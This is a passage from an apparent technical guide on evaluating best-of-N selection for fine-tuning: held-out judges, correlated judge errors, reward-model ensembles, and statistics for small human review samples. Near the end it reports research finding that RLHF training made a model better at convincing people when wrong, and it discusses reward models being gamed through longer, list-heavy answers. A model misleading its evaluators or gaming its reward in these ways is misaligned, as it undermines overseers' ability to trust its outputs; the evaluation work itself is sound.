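5. For N = 1, 4, 16 and 64, let A pick the winner, and average both A's and B's scores for that winner over all subsets of size N.
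6. Compare B's averages across the settings, prompt by prompt.

Step 5 uses the earlier subset formula for estimating the best score in a pool. For B's average, the candidates stay sorted by A's score, but the formula uses B's scores. Drawing a separate pool for each of the four values of N would take 85 candidates per prompt instead of 64 and give noisier averages.

If B is expensive to run, the developer can skip scoring most of the candidates that A ranks low. With N = 16, the winner is among A's top 16 of the 64 candidates 99.5% of the time. With N = 4, it is outside the top 16 about 31% of the time, so B still needs to score some of the other 48. B could score the top 16 and a random 8 of the other 48, with each of those 8 weighted by six. That reduces the number of scores B produces from 57,600 to 21,600.

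Here are invented results, on a scale where both scorers give an average of 0 at T = 0.7 and N = 1:

| T | Scorer | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A | 0 | 0.62 | 1.06 | 1.40 |
| | B | 0 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | A | −0.20 | 0.73 | 1.39 | 1.91 |
| | B | −0.20 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 1.3 | A | −0.90 | 0.34 | 1.22 | 1.91 |
| | B | −0.90 | −0.25 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

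At T = 1.0, going from 16 to 64 candidates raises judge A's score by 0.52 and judge B's by only 0.03. At N = 64, A's score is the same at T = 1.0 and T = 1.3, but B's is much lower at T = 1.3. The developer should therefore choose T = 1.0 and N = 16, which takes a quarter of the generation compute of N = 64.

Small differences in B's averages may be due to chance. If the difference between two settings has a standard deviation of 0.9 across prompts, its average over 300 prompts has a standard error of about 0.05. The gain of 0.03 from N = 16 to N = 64 would then be smaller than the standard error, while the lead of 0.15 for T = 1.0 over T = 0.7 at N = 16 would be about three times as large as the standard error and is probably real.

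A gap between A's and B's scores is normal, since even a useful scorer overrates the candidates it selects. Whether B's score is still rising is more informative. B can be noisy and still be useful, because errors unrelated to A's choices average out over many prompts.

### Training on randomly selected candidates

A sweep compares candidates, but a better selected set doesn't always train a better model. As a control, the code that accompanies Lambert's textbook trains one model on the highest-reward candidates and another on randomly selected ones, all from the same pool of answers to GSM8K's grade-school problems.

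The control for a run trained on the best candidate per prompt is a run trained on a random candidate per prompt. For a run trained on the best K candidates overall, the control is a run trained on K random candidates. If the reward-selected run doesn't beat its control, Lambert concludes that the reward model or the sampled candidates provide no useful signal on those problems. Both runs can still beat the original model, since training on any of its own answers may improve formatting, as in Chaudhry's experiment.

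The control for the best K overall is harder to interpret because that rule can favor easy prompts. The two runs then differ in their prompts as well as in the quality of their answers. Drawing the same number of random candidates from each prompt as the rule selected would remove the difference in prompts.

Running the control at two temperatures separates the effect of temperature from that of selection. In this invented example, the percentages are the share of test prompts on which judge B prefers the trained model's answer to the original model's:

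| T | Random candidate | Highest-scoring candidate | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 52% | 54% | 2 points |
| 1.0 | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

Without selection, the higher temperature lowers the score by two points. But it also gives the scorer more to choose from, so selection adds three more points than it does at 0.7. If selection had added only two points at both temperatures, the developer would do better to stay at 0.7.

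The random half of the answers in the OpenThoughts experiments served as a similar control and helped show that the filters weren't worth keeping.

### Keeping the judge held out

Each time a developer uses held-out judge B to choose a setting, B becomes a little less independent. If 12 settings were equally good and each of B's average scores had an independent error of 0.05, the highest average would still exceed the true value by about 0.08.

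Fresh prompts remove this kind of luck but not B's biases. If B overrates long answers, every decision based on its scores favors settings that produce longer ones. After several rounds of tuning, the training data reflect B's biases much as they reflect A's, because B has become part of the selection process even though it never scored a training candidate.

The developer can keep a third judge and a fresh set of prompts for one final comparison between the new setting and the old one. If the result is disappointing and the developer keeps tuning until the third judge gives a good result, that judge is no longer held out either. B also stops being held out if the developer adds it to a group of scorers that select the data.

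Touvron and colleagues at Meta made two outside checks of this kind on Llama 2. They compared candidate versions of the model using their latest in-house reward models, which was cheaper than asking people. To guard against drift from human preferences, they also used a more general reward model trained on public preference datasets. They saw no divergence and suggest that regular updates to the models may have prevented it, but they give no figures.

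The other check compared Llama 2 with ChatGPT on 584 helpfulness prompts and 1,586 safety prompts. The in-house reward models rated Llama 2 higher on both from the third version trained with human feedback onward. GPT-4, shown each pair of answers in random order, gave Llama 2 a smaller lead, though the latest version still had a win rate above 60%.

Human raters were less favorable. On about 4,000 other helpfulness prompts, the largest Llama 2 model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%, so it won about 53% of those without a tie. The prompts differ, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, the in-house judges gave the most favorable results and human raters the least, which is consistent with judges close to the training process overrating its results.

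### When two judges make the same mistakes

B is a good check only if its errors are independent of A's. Suppose that each score is the true quality plus an error, that quality has standard deviation s, and that both judges' errors have standard deviation σ and correlation r. If everything is normally distributed, the best of N candidates according to A exceeds the average by these amounts:

| Measure | Expected gain |
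|---|---|
| A's score | c_N √(s² + σ²) |
| True quality | c_N s²/√(s² + σ²) |
| B's score | c_N (s² + rσ²)/√(s² + σ²) |

With s = σ = 1 and N = 16, the true gain is 1.25, but the gain measured with A is 2.50. The gain measured with B is 1.25 if r = 0 and 1.87 if r = 0.5. If r = 1, B gives the same result as A and so adds no information.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured this effect with reward models trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. One reward model then picked the best of N summaries, and others scored its choice. These are the average scores for the largest size, with three billion parameters:

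| Judge | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The selecting model itself | 0.67 | 1.78 | 2.45 | 2.88 |
| Models from the same pretrained copy | 0.67 | 1.66 | 2.26 | 2.63 |
| Models from other pretrained copies | 0.67 | 1.51 | 2.02 | 2.35 |

From N = 1 to N = 64, judges fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy as the selecting model measured 89% of the gain it measured, and judges from other copies measured 76%. Fine-tuning the same pretrained copy again with a new seed therefore gives a poor held-out judge. Even the judges from other copies were trained on the same preference data, so the true gain may be smaller than they measured.

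Accuracy on ordinary test data did not reveal these differences. At the largest size, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But two models trained from different pretrained copies gave the same summary the highest score out of 16 only 40% of the time.

Judges from different companies can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas picking among the wrong options at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

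Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did, even when their makers and architectures differed, so two of the strongest available judges may share many errors. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ either. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

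They also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to judging open-ended answers. Using human ratings as the reference, they found a correlation of about 0.65 between the errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies. In the example above, B would report a gain of 2.06 instead of 1.25 if r were 0.65. The real correlation may be lower, because any mistake in a human rating shows up as an error shared by every model.

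A judge that answers each question itself and accepts any matching answer will accept a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake as the model. Suppose that, on 1,000 questions, the model gets 600 right, the judge gets 800 right, and both are wrong on 150. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 150, the judge accepts 90 wrong answers. It also accepts the 550 answers that both got right and rejects the 50 that only the model got right, so it estimates the model's accuracy at 64% instead of 60%. In practice, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same provider, and underrated more accurate ones.

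This bias could also distort a comparison of temperatures. At a low temperature, a model tends to make its most typical mistakes, which another model is probably most likely to share. At a higher temperature, its mistakes are more varied, and the judge may catch more of them. B could then make the low temperature look better than it is. This is a conjecture, but a developer could test it on problems with known answers.

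Self-preference is a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that it can extend to models from the same family. Preference leakage is a related problem in which a judge favors a student model trained on answers from that judge or a closely related model. For instance, if a developer samples from a teacher and uses another version of the teacher as B, B may reward the student for sounding like the teacher. Changing T can change how closely the student copies the teacher's style, so preference leakage could affect which setting the developer chooses as well as the overall score.

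Sharing preference data can have a similar effect. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated models trained with reinforcement learning using both a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the training scorer and a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not seen that data. The PaLM 2 evaluations revealed more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

The best available choice for B is therefore a model from another family, trained on different preference data and unrelated to the model that wrote the answers. The developer can then use problems with an answer key to test whether B's errors are independent of A's. If they are, and A accepts 20% of wrong answers while B accepts 10%, about 2% of wrong answers should be accepted by both. If 8% are accepted by both, B misses many of the errors that A misses. Errors on mathematics problems may not predict errors on essays, which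 is one reason to correct a judge with human labels.

### Penalizing disagreement

Several scorers with different errors can also select the data together, as an ensemble. The developer then keeps the candidate with the highest value of

$$\text{mean}-\lambda\cdot\text{standard deviation},$$

where both are computed over the scorers' ratings of that candidate. The number λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Here are two candidates rated by three scorers:

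| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 4 | 7.33 | 2.36 | **7.33** | 6.15 |
| 7, 7, 7 | 7.00 | 0 | 7.00 | **7.00** |

With λ = 0, the first candidate wins because two scorers rate it very highly. The ranking switches at about λ = 0.14, so the second candidate wins at λ = 0.5. The penalty helps if the third scorer gave the first candidate a low score for an invented source that the others missed, but it does harm if the low score came from misjudging an unusual but correct argument.

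The scorers need a common scale for this to work. Adding a constant to all of one reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't affect the ranking by mean, but it does change the standard deviations across models. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by training each reward model to keep its scores centered near zero. A developer with finished reward models could instead standardize each model's scores for the prompt by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.

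Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested a version that subtracts λ times the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. With λ = 0.5, the first candidate's value would fall to 4.56. Doubling every score doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so λ has to be chosen separately for each formula. They also tried ranking candidates by their mean score and by their lowest score.

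Their setup resembled that of Gao and colleagues. A seven-billion-parameter reference model replaced human raters, and the five small reward models differed only in their random seeds. They drew up to 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts. With correct labels, all three ensemble rules improved the final quality score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. When they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters, the improvement reached about 75%. With these flipped labels, the quality score declined at large N under the plain mean, but not under the lowest score or the variance penalty.

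Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and much smaller pools, and found less benefit from the penalty. They compared ensembles of five reward models that scored answers by either the mean or the mean minus one standard deviation. The table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the starting model, according to a larger reward model.

| Scorer | Rule | Summaries, N = 64 | Assistant answers, N = 32 |
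|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | Highest score | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Same pretrained copy | Mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| | Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Different pretrained copies | Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| | Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |

Using more varied scorers helped on both tasks. Subtracting the standard deviation did not, though with the smallest reward models it did slightly better than the plain mean on summaries. Coste and colleagues also used small reward models, along with noisy labels and very large N, all of which make a candidate more likely to win because of a large scoring error. A developer drawing 16 or 64 candidates with a good reward model is closer to the conditions in the table and should probably start with the plain mean.

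### Disagreement that grows with temperature

Even if the penalty doesn't improve selection, disagreement among the scorers can be a sign that the temperature is too high. At each temperature in the sweep, the developer can compute the average standard deviation across scorers, both for all candidates and for the winners alone.

Suppose these figures are 0.5 and 0.5 at T = 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 at T = 1.0, and 0.9 and 1.6 at T = 1.3. At the highest temperature, the scorers disagree more about the text in general and far more about the winners. This suggests that many candidates win because one scorer badly overrates them, so the developer should read some of the winners before using that temperature.

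Some increase in disagreement between scorers is harmless when the temperature rises. The candidates then differ more in quality, so scorers that use their scales slightly differently disagree by larger amounts. Dividing the disagreement by the spread of the candidates' average scores within each prompt helps correct for this. If the ratio stays level, the scorers can still distinguish candidates about as well as before.

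The evidence for this warning is indirect. When Coste and colleagues used reinforcement learning to optimize a model against the plain mean, the variance between the scorers rose by a factor of about 2.5 with noisy labels, but by only 20% when they penalized the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models' rankings of answers became less similar as reinforcement learning went on. In both experiments, the answers moved away from the reward models' training data. A high temperature can also cause this, but neither experiment compared sampling temperatures.

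### What an ensemble misses

Low disagreement doesn't mean a candidate is good. If all three scorers give 9 to a bad answer because it is long, the standard deviation is zero and no value of λ lowers its score.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors after reinforcement learning with ensembles. About 8% of the assistant answers in the preference data were lists, but after training the share rose to roughly 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward models scored news summaries for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a vague statement is less likely to be false. All members of each ensemble rewarded these changes.

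Selecting from 16 candidates changes a model less than reinforcement learning does, but several rounds of selection could change it in the same direction. Developers can watch for this without another judge by recording the length of the selected answers and the share that contain lists or numbers. If the average length of the answers A selects doubles between N = 4 and N = 64 while B's score stays level, the extra candidates are probably just making the selected answers longer.

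Ensembles also need extra memory and compute. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) raises this objection and seeks to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model instead. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other researchers' ways of reducing what ensembles need. Some share one large network among several small output layers. Others give each member its own small set of added weights (LoRA adapters), which one comparison found more effective against reward hacking. Another approach averages the weights of several reward models into one. Scoring then takes no more memory or compute than with a single model, but there are no separate scores for measuring disagreement.

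Ensemble members that share most of their weights probably also make most of the same errors. The results with different pretrained copies suggest that three unrelated scorers may work better than five variants of the same one, although no experiment here makes that exact comparison.

Penalizing disagreement among scorers can also remove the answers that a higher temperature was supposed to find. Scores for an unusual solution are likely to vary because the scorers were trained on few like it, so the penalty favors familiar solutions. Coste and colleagues note that ranking by the lowest score can reduce performance because it is so conservative. With three scorers, a new approach can be rejected because one of them scores it too low, even if the other two score it highly.

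To see whether this is happening, a developer can find the prompts where λ = 0 and λ = 0.5 select different candidates and have B compare each pair in both orders. Counting the distinct approaches in each selected set shows how much variety the penalty removes. If neither set clearly wins and the penalized set contains fewer approaches, the plain mean (λ = 0) is the better choice.

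## Checking settings with small human samples

Because automated judges can share errors, developers also need people to read some of the answers. With a few hundred human verdicts, developers can estimate what share of the selected answers are bad and see whether one setting clearly beats another. They can't rule out rare errors or separate two nearly equal settings. Reading the answers also reveals problems that no scorer measures, such as Llama 2 getting worse at rhyming during fine-tuning.

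### How often the selected set contains bad answers

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 random answers from a selected set of 8,000 and finds nothing wrong. If a share b of the set is bad, the chance of drawing 100 good answers is (1 − b)^100, which falls to 5% when b is about 3%. At 95% confidence, up to about 3% of the set, or 240 answers, could still be bad. For other sample sizes, 3 divided by the number of answers read approximates this limit, so ruling out an error rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers, all of them good.

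When the reviewer does find bad answers, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate. If the reviewer reads n answers and a share p̂ of them is bad, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Six bad answers in 60 give a range of about 5% to 20%. The simpler formula p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) gives 2% to 18%, and it shrinks to a single point at zero when the reviewer finds no bad answers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items and recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. He advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, because they are usually too narrow at these sizes.

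These calculations assume that verdicts are independent, but answers to the same prompt tend to be good or bad together. If a reviewer reads four answers to each of 25 prompts and the verdicts within a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 answers give about as much information as 40 independent ones. It is better to spread the sample over as many prompts as possible.

### Whether one setting gives better answers

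Counting bad answers is an inefficient way to compare settings. If the true rates were 5% at one temperature and 10% at another, a reviewer would need to read about 430 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

Blind paired comparisons also pick up differences between acceptable answers. For each prompt, a reviewer sees the selected answer from each setting, unlabeled and in random order, and picks the better one. Blinding matters because, according to *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), user ratings of language models reflect expectations more than performance.

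If reviewers prefer one setting's answer with probability p, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is about

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\cdot 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}.$$

| True preference | 70% | 65% | 60% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs needed | 47 | 85 | 194 | about 780 |

Halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to detect it. A check with 50 pairs can therefore confirm a large improvement, but a tie doesn't rule out a small one.

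Ties don't count toward these totals, and settings that differ only in N produce many of them. If the N = 16 pool is the first 16 of the same 64 candidates, both settings select the same answer for a quarter of the prompts. You then need about 259 prompts to get 194 pairs of different answers, though nobody has to read the identical pairs.

Reviewers can also mark each answer as good or bad. For these paired verdicts, Arawjo recommends McNemar's test with a mid-p value, which uses only the prompts where the two verdicts differ. Suppose the first setting's answer is the only bad one on 17 prompts, and the second's is the only bad one on 7. If the settings were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 6.4% of the time. The mid-p method counts the observed split at half its probability, which lowers the figure to 4.3%.

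Small samples are especially unreliable for choosing among many options. Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 support tickets from a set of 120 and compared eight prompts for classifying them. In 43% of the draws, the prompt that scored highest on the 20 tickets was not the best overall. A developer can use a held-out judge to narrow the choice to two settings before asking people to compare them. Three settings require three comparisons, and keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% raises the number of pairs needed for each comparison from 194 to about 260.

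The same method can compare answers from two trained models, which is closer to the developer's goal.

### Which answers to read

A random sample gives an unbiased error rate, but most of the answers in it will be fine. To find more errors, reviewers can read extra answers on which the judges disagree, answers with extreme scores and unusually long answers. The developer must then reweight the results, as in this invented example:

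| Group | Answers in the set | Answers read | Bad answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 60 | 15 (25%) |
| Not flagged | 7,200 | 60 | 3 (5%) |

Flagged answers are a tenth of the set, so the correct estimate is 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 5% = 7%. Pooling the results gives 18 bad answers in 120, or 15%, which is too high because flagged answers are overrepresented in the sample.

Reading 120 random answers would find only about 8 bad ones, but it would lower the standard error of the estimated rate from 2.6 to 2.3 percentage points. Reading 22 flagged and 98 unflagged answers would lower it to 2.2 points. The best split therefore depends on whether the developer mainly wants examples of errors or a precise estimate of the rate.

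Developers can also give each answer its own probability of human review. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) bases this probability on a language model's stated confidence in its own label. Weighting each human verdict by one over the answer's probability of review keeps the estimate unbiased. Every answer needs some chance of review, because otherwise reviewers would never find errors that occur only in answers that seemed safe to skip.

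### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a judge's verdicts on many answers with human verdicts on a few. It uses the human verdicts to estimate the judge's average error and correct for it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, showed on several real tasks that confidence intervals built from a model's predictions alone did not contain the true value.

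Let Ȳ be the average human verdict on n answers, f̄_n the judge's average on the same answers, and f̄_N its average on N other answers, where N here is the size of the judge's sample and not the candidate count. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n).$$

With λ = 0, this is just the human average. With λ = 1, it is the judge's average on the large sample plus the average difference between human and judge on the small one. The most precise estimate comes from

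$$\lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)},$$

so the judge has more influence when its verdicts track the human ones closely.

For example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of 5,000 random answers from the selected set. Reviewers accept 81% of another 200, and the judge accepts 88% of the same 200. The judge's lower acceptance rate on the 200 suggests that the reviewers happened to get a slightly worse batch, so the estimate should be a little above 81%. With λ = 1, it is 83%.

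The best λ depends on how often the judge and the reviewers disagree. If the judge alone accepts 18 of the 200 answers and the reviewers alone accept 4, the best λ is about 0.70 and the estimate is 82.4%. The standard error falls from 2.8 to 2.2 percentage points, as if the reviewers had read 309 answers instead of 200.

PPI works even with a biased judge, but the human-labeled sample must be random and separate from any answers used to tune the judge. Estimating λ from the same labels can make the interval slightly too narrow.

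When developers compare settings, they need to measure the judge's bias under each one, because the bias can differ between settings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, people completed tasks with help from different language models. A judge gave work produced with GPT models an average of 3.85 and work produced with Claude models 3.56, while human raters gave 3.52 and 3.40. The judge overrated both groups, and the gap between its averages was more than twice the gap between the human ones (0.29 versus 0.12).

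The solution is to apply the formula to differences between paired answers. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested this on machine translation in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* by repeatedly sampling from large sets of human ratings. With one language-model judge, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction with human ratings, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone. Having the two systems translate different texts instead of the same ones increased the variance by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

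The standard PPI test can give too many false alarms when there are few human labels. Gao, Sicilia and Shi found a permutation test more reliable. It randomly reverses the signs of the paired differences many times and counts how often the result is as large as the real one. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per setting, and his software doesn't report corrected results with fewer than 15.

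PPI also works when the answers are split into groups, such as the flagged and unflagged ones above. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues found in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) that well-chosen groups can make the intervals considerably narrower.

### How many human labels a judge can save

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for pass-or-fail verdicts on random samples, no unbiased method can stretch the human labels by more than a factor of

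$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

however many answers the judge rates. In the example with 200 human verdicts, ρ² is 0.37, so they can never be worth more than about 316.

If a judge agrees with the true verdicts no more often than the evaluated model is right, its labels can at most double the value of the human labels. This makes a good selected set hard to check with only a few human labels. When 95% of the answers are good, only a judge that agrees with people more than 95% of the time can exceed that limit.

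High agreement alone does not guarantee any saving. If 90% of answers are good, a judge that rejects 10% at random would get the average right and agree with the true verdicts 82% of the time. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good, so ρ is zero and the judge saves the reviewers no work.

In experiments on multiple-choice questions, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as a judge cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On chatbot comparisons, the reduction was always less than half. Judges have improved since 2024, but so have the models they evaluate. A judge can still reduce the number of labels further when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

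*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a planning rule that a judge reduces the number of human labels needed by a share of about ρ². Suppose a judge agrees with a reviewer on 80% of pairs and errs equally in both directions. Then ρ² is about 0.36, and detecting a 60% preference takes about 125 human comparisons instead of 194, plus many more by the judge. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile when ρ² is at least about 0.4. At that level, each human label counted for 1.57 times as much on average in his simulations. Below 0.2, he advises using the human labels alone.

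The correlation ρ may be lower on selected answers than in the judge's published results, because selection removes many of the obviously bad answers, which are the easiest for a judge to score correctly. Developers should therefore measure ρ on selected answers, and also on differences between paired answers if they are comparing settings.

### When raters disagree

In Meta's human evaluation of Llama 2, agreement between raters ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Gwet's AC2. This measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it gives partial credit for near matches. Agreement was lower when the two models had similar win rates, as two reasonable settings usually do.

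Experts often disagree too. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rated conversations for conflict resolution and project management. Even after several rounds of practice, their Cohen's κ, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.45 to 0.64. Agreement can also vary widely between criteria. Two experts who rated emotional-support replies for *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reached a κ of 0.80 on soothing and 0.69 on reframing the problem, but 0.40 on a third criterion, Endorse.

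Agreement between reviewers looks worst when nearly all the answers are good. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts gave mostly near-perfect scores, and the average correlation between two experts was 0.158. When answers differ so little, small differences in taste decide the ranking. Reviewers of a selected set may face the same problem, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean they were careless.

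Disagreement among reviewers makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose careful deliberation would favor the new setting in 60% of pairs, but a single reviewer agrees with that verdict only 80% of the time. The reviewer would then prefer the new setting in 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of pairs, and detecting that preference takes about 540 pairs instead of 194. Taking the majority of three independent reviewers reduces this to about 310 pairs but requires 930 ratings. If prompts are plentiful, getting one rating for each of many pairs is more efficient, with a second person rating perhaps 50 of them to measure agreement.

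Proofs and medical advice need expert reviewers, while the intended readers may be the best judges of whether an explanation is clear. Agreement among language models can't replace either group. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) compared the labels that people and five language models assigned to messages, measuring overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Overlap was 0.37 to 0.68 between pairs of models and about 0.52 between people, but it averaged only 0.30 between models and people.

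### Errors that people miss

People can approve a wrong answer because it is convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares how people evaluated a model's answers before and after it was trained on human feedback. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long texts, where the researchers could check correctness automatically. The paper reports that this training made the model better at convincing people even when it was wrong.

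Rejection-sampling fine-tuning could have a similar effect if its reward model was trained on human approval, because human reviewers may overrate the same answers that the reward model does. Neither a higher reward score nor a higher human preference would then prove that a larger N gives more correct answers.

Developers should run automatic checks wherever they exist, even if people will also read the answers. A program may look correct but crash on an empty list, and a reviewer may not notice a small arithmetic error on the second page of a solution. Unit tests and a calculator can catch such errors reliably. Software can also check that quotations match their source and that an answer keeps to a required length.

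When errors can't be checked automatically, developers can estimate how many the reviewers miss by mixing in answers known to be wrong, such as programs that fail hidden tests. If reviewers approve 8 of 20 such answers, they miss about 40%, with a 95% interval of 22% to 61%. If they reject 6% of the real sample and never reject a good answer, the true share of bad answers is about 10%. The uncertainty in the miss rate alone gives a range of 8% to 15%. The planted errors should resemble those in the real answers, since reviewers who catch obvious mistakes may still miss subtle ones.
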